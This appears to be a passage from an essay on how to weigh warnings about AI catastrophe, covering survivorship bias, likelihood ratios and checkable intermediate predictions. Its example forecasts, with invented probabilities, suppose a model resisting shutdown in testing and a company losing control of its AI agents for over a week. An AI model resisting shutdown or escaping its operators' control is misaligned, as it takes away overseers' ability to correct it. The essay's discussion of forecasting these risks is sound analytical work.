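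Survivors can never see a warning of extinction come true. If 1,000 planets each faced ten independent 10% risks of extinction, about 349 would survive on average. To their inhabitants, all ten warnings would look like false alarms, even though the stated probabilities were right. Philosophers disagree about whether survivors can treat their survival as evidence. On one view they can, because survival was certain if the risks were zero but had only a 35% chance if each was 10%, a likelihood ratio of 1 to 0.35. On another, anyone who asks the question must have survived, so survival doesn't favour either hypothesis and the ratio is 1 to 1. On both views, a run of false alarms is at most weak evidence that the danger is small.

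Anyone whose warning about AI does not come true may be tempted to cite the year 2000 problem in their defence. If companies slow down and no disaster follows, the people who warned can say that the slowdown prevented it. They may be right, but someone whose fears were baseless could say the same. The claim is more convincing if they said beforehand which measures would prevent which accidents, and if those accidents still happen at companies that don't take those measures.

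Many people would survive a smaller AI disaster and could judge what experts had told them. An executive or critic who had said there was no danger would then be in De Bernardinis's position, at least to the public.

### Intermediate predictions

A speaker can build a record before then by predicting events that should come before the catastrophe if the speaker's account is right. Coxon came close to making such a prediction when he told Axios he feared that competition would lead Anthropic to compromise on safety. To make it checkable, he would have to add a date, a probability and a definition of "compromise".

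Suppose a worried researcher and a sceptic give these invented probabilities for events by the end of 2028:

| Event | Researcher | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| AI halves the time that a standard set of AI research tasks takes | 80% | 30% |
| Independent testers find a model that resists shutdown in at least 5% of runs | 70% | 20% |
| A company takes more than a week to regain control of its AI agents | 40% | 5% |

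If the researcher and the sceptic both treat the three events as independent, the researcher's probability that all three will happen is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.4 = 22.4%, and the sceptic's is 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.3%.

| What happens by the end of 2028 | Who is favoured | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| All three events | Researcher | 75 to 1 |
| The first two | Researcher | 5.9 to 1 |
| Only the first | Sceptic | 1.6 to 1 |
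| None | Sceptic | 15 to 1 |

If the researcher had also given a 3% chance of extinction by then, and a sceptic had said zero, survival alone would be only slight evidence in the sceptic's favour. The sceptic would have given survival a 100% chance and the researcher 97%, a ratio of 1 to 0.97.

A speaker could build an impressive record by predicting only what everyone expects, so the useful predictions are those on which the two sides disagree. The two sides should also agree in advance on who will judge the results. If publishing a prediction would be dangerous, for example because it describes a new kind of attack, the speaker can publish a hash of it first and release the text later. Anthropic published hashes of its reports of software flaws.

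The record also covers only the steps the researcher predicted. If all three events happened, the sceptic would have to concede that she had understood how AI was developing, but her successes would give him little reason to stop doubting that losing control of AI for a week makes extinction likely.
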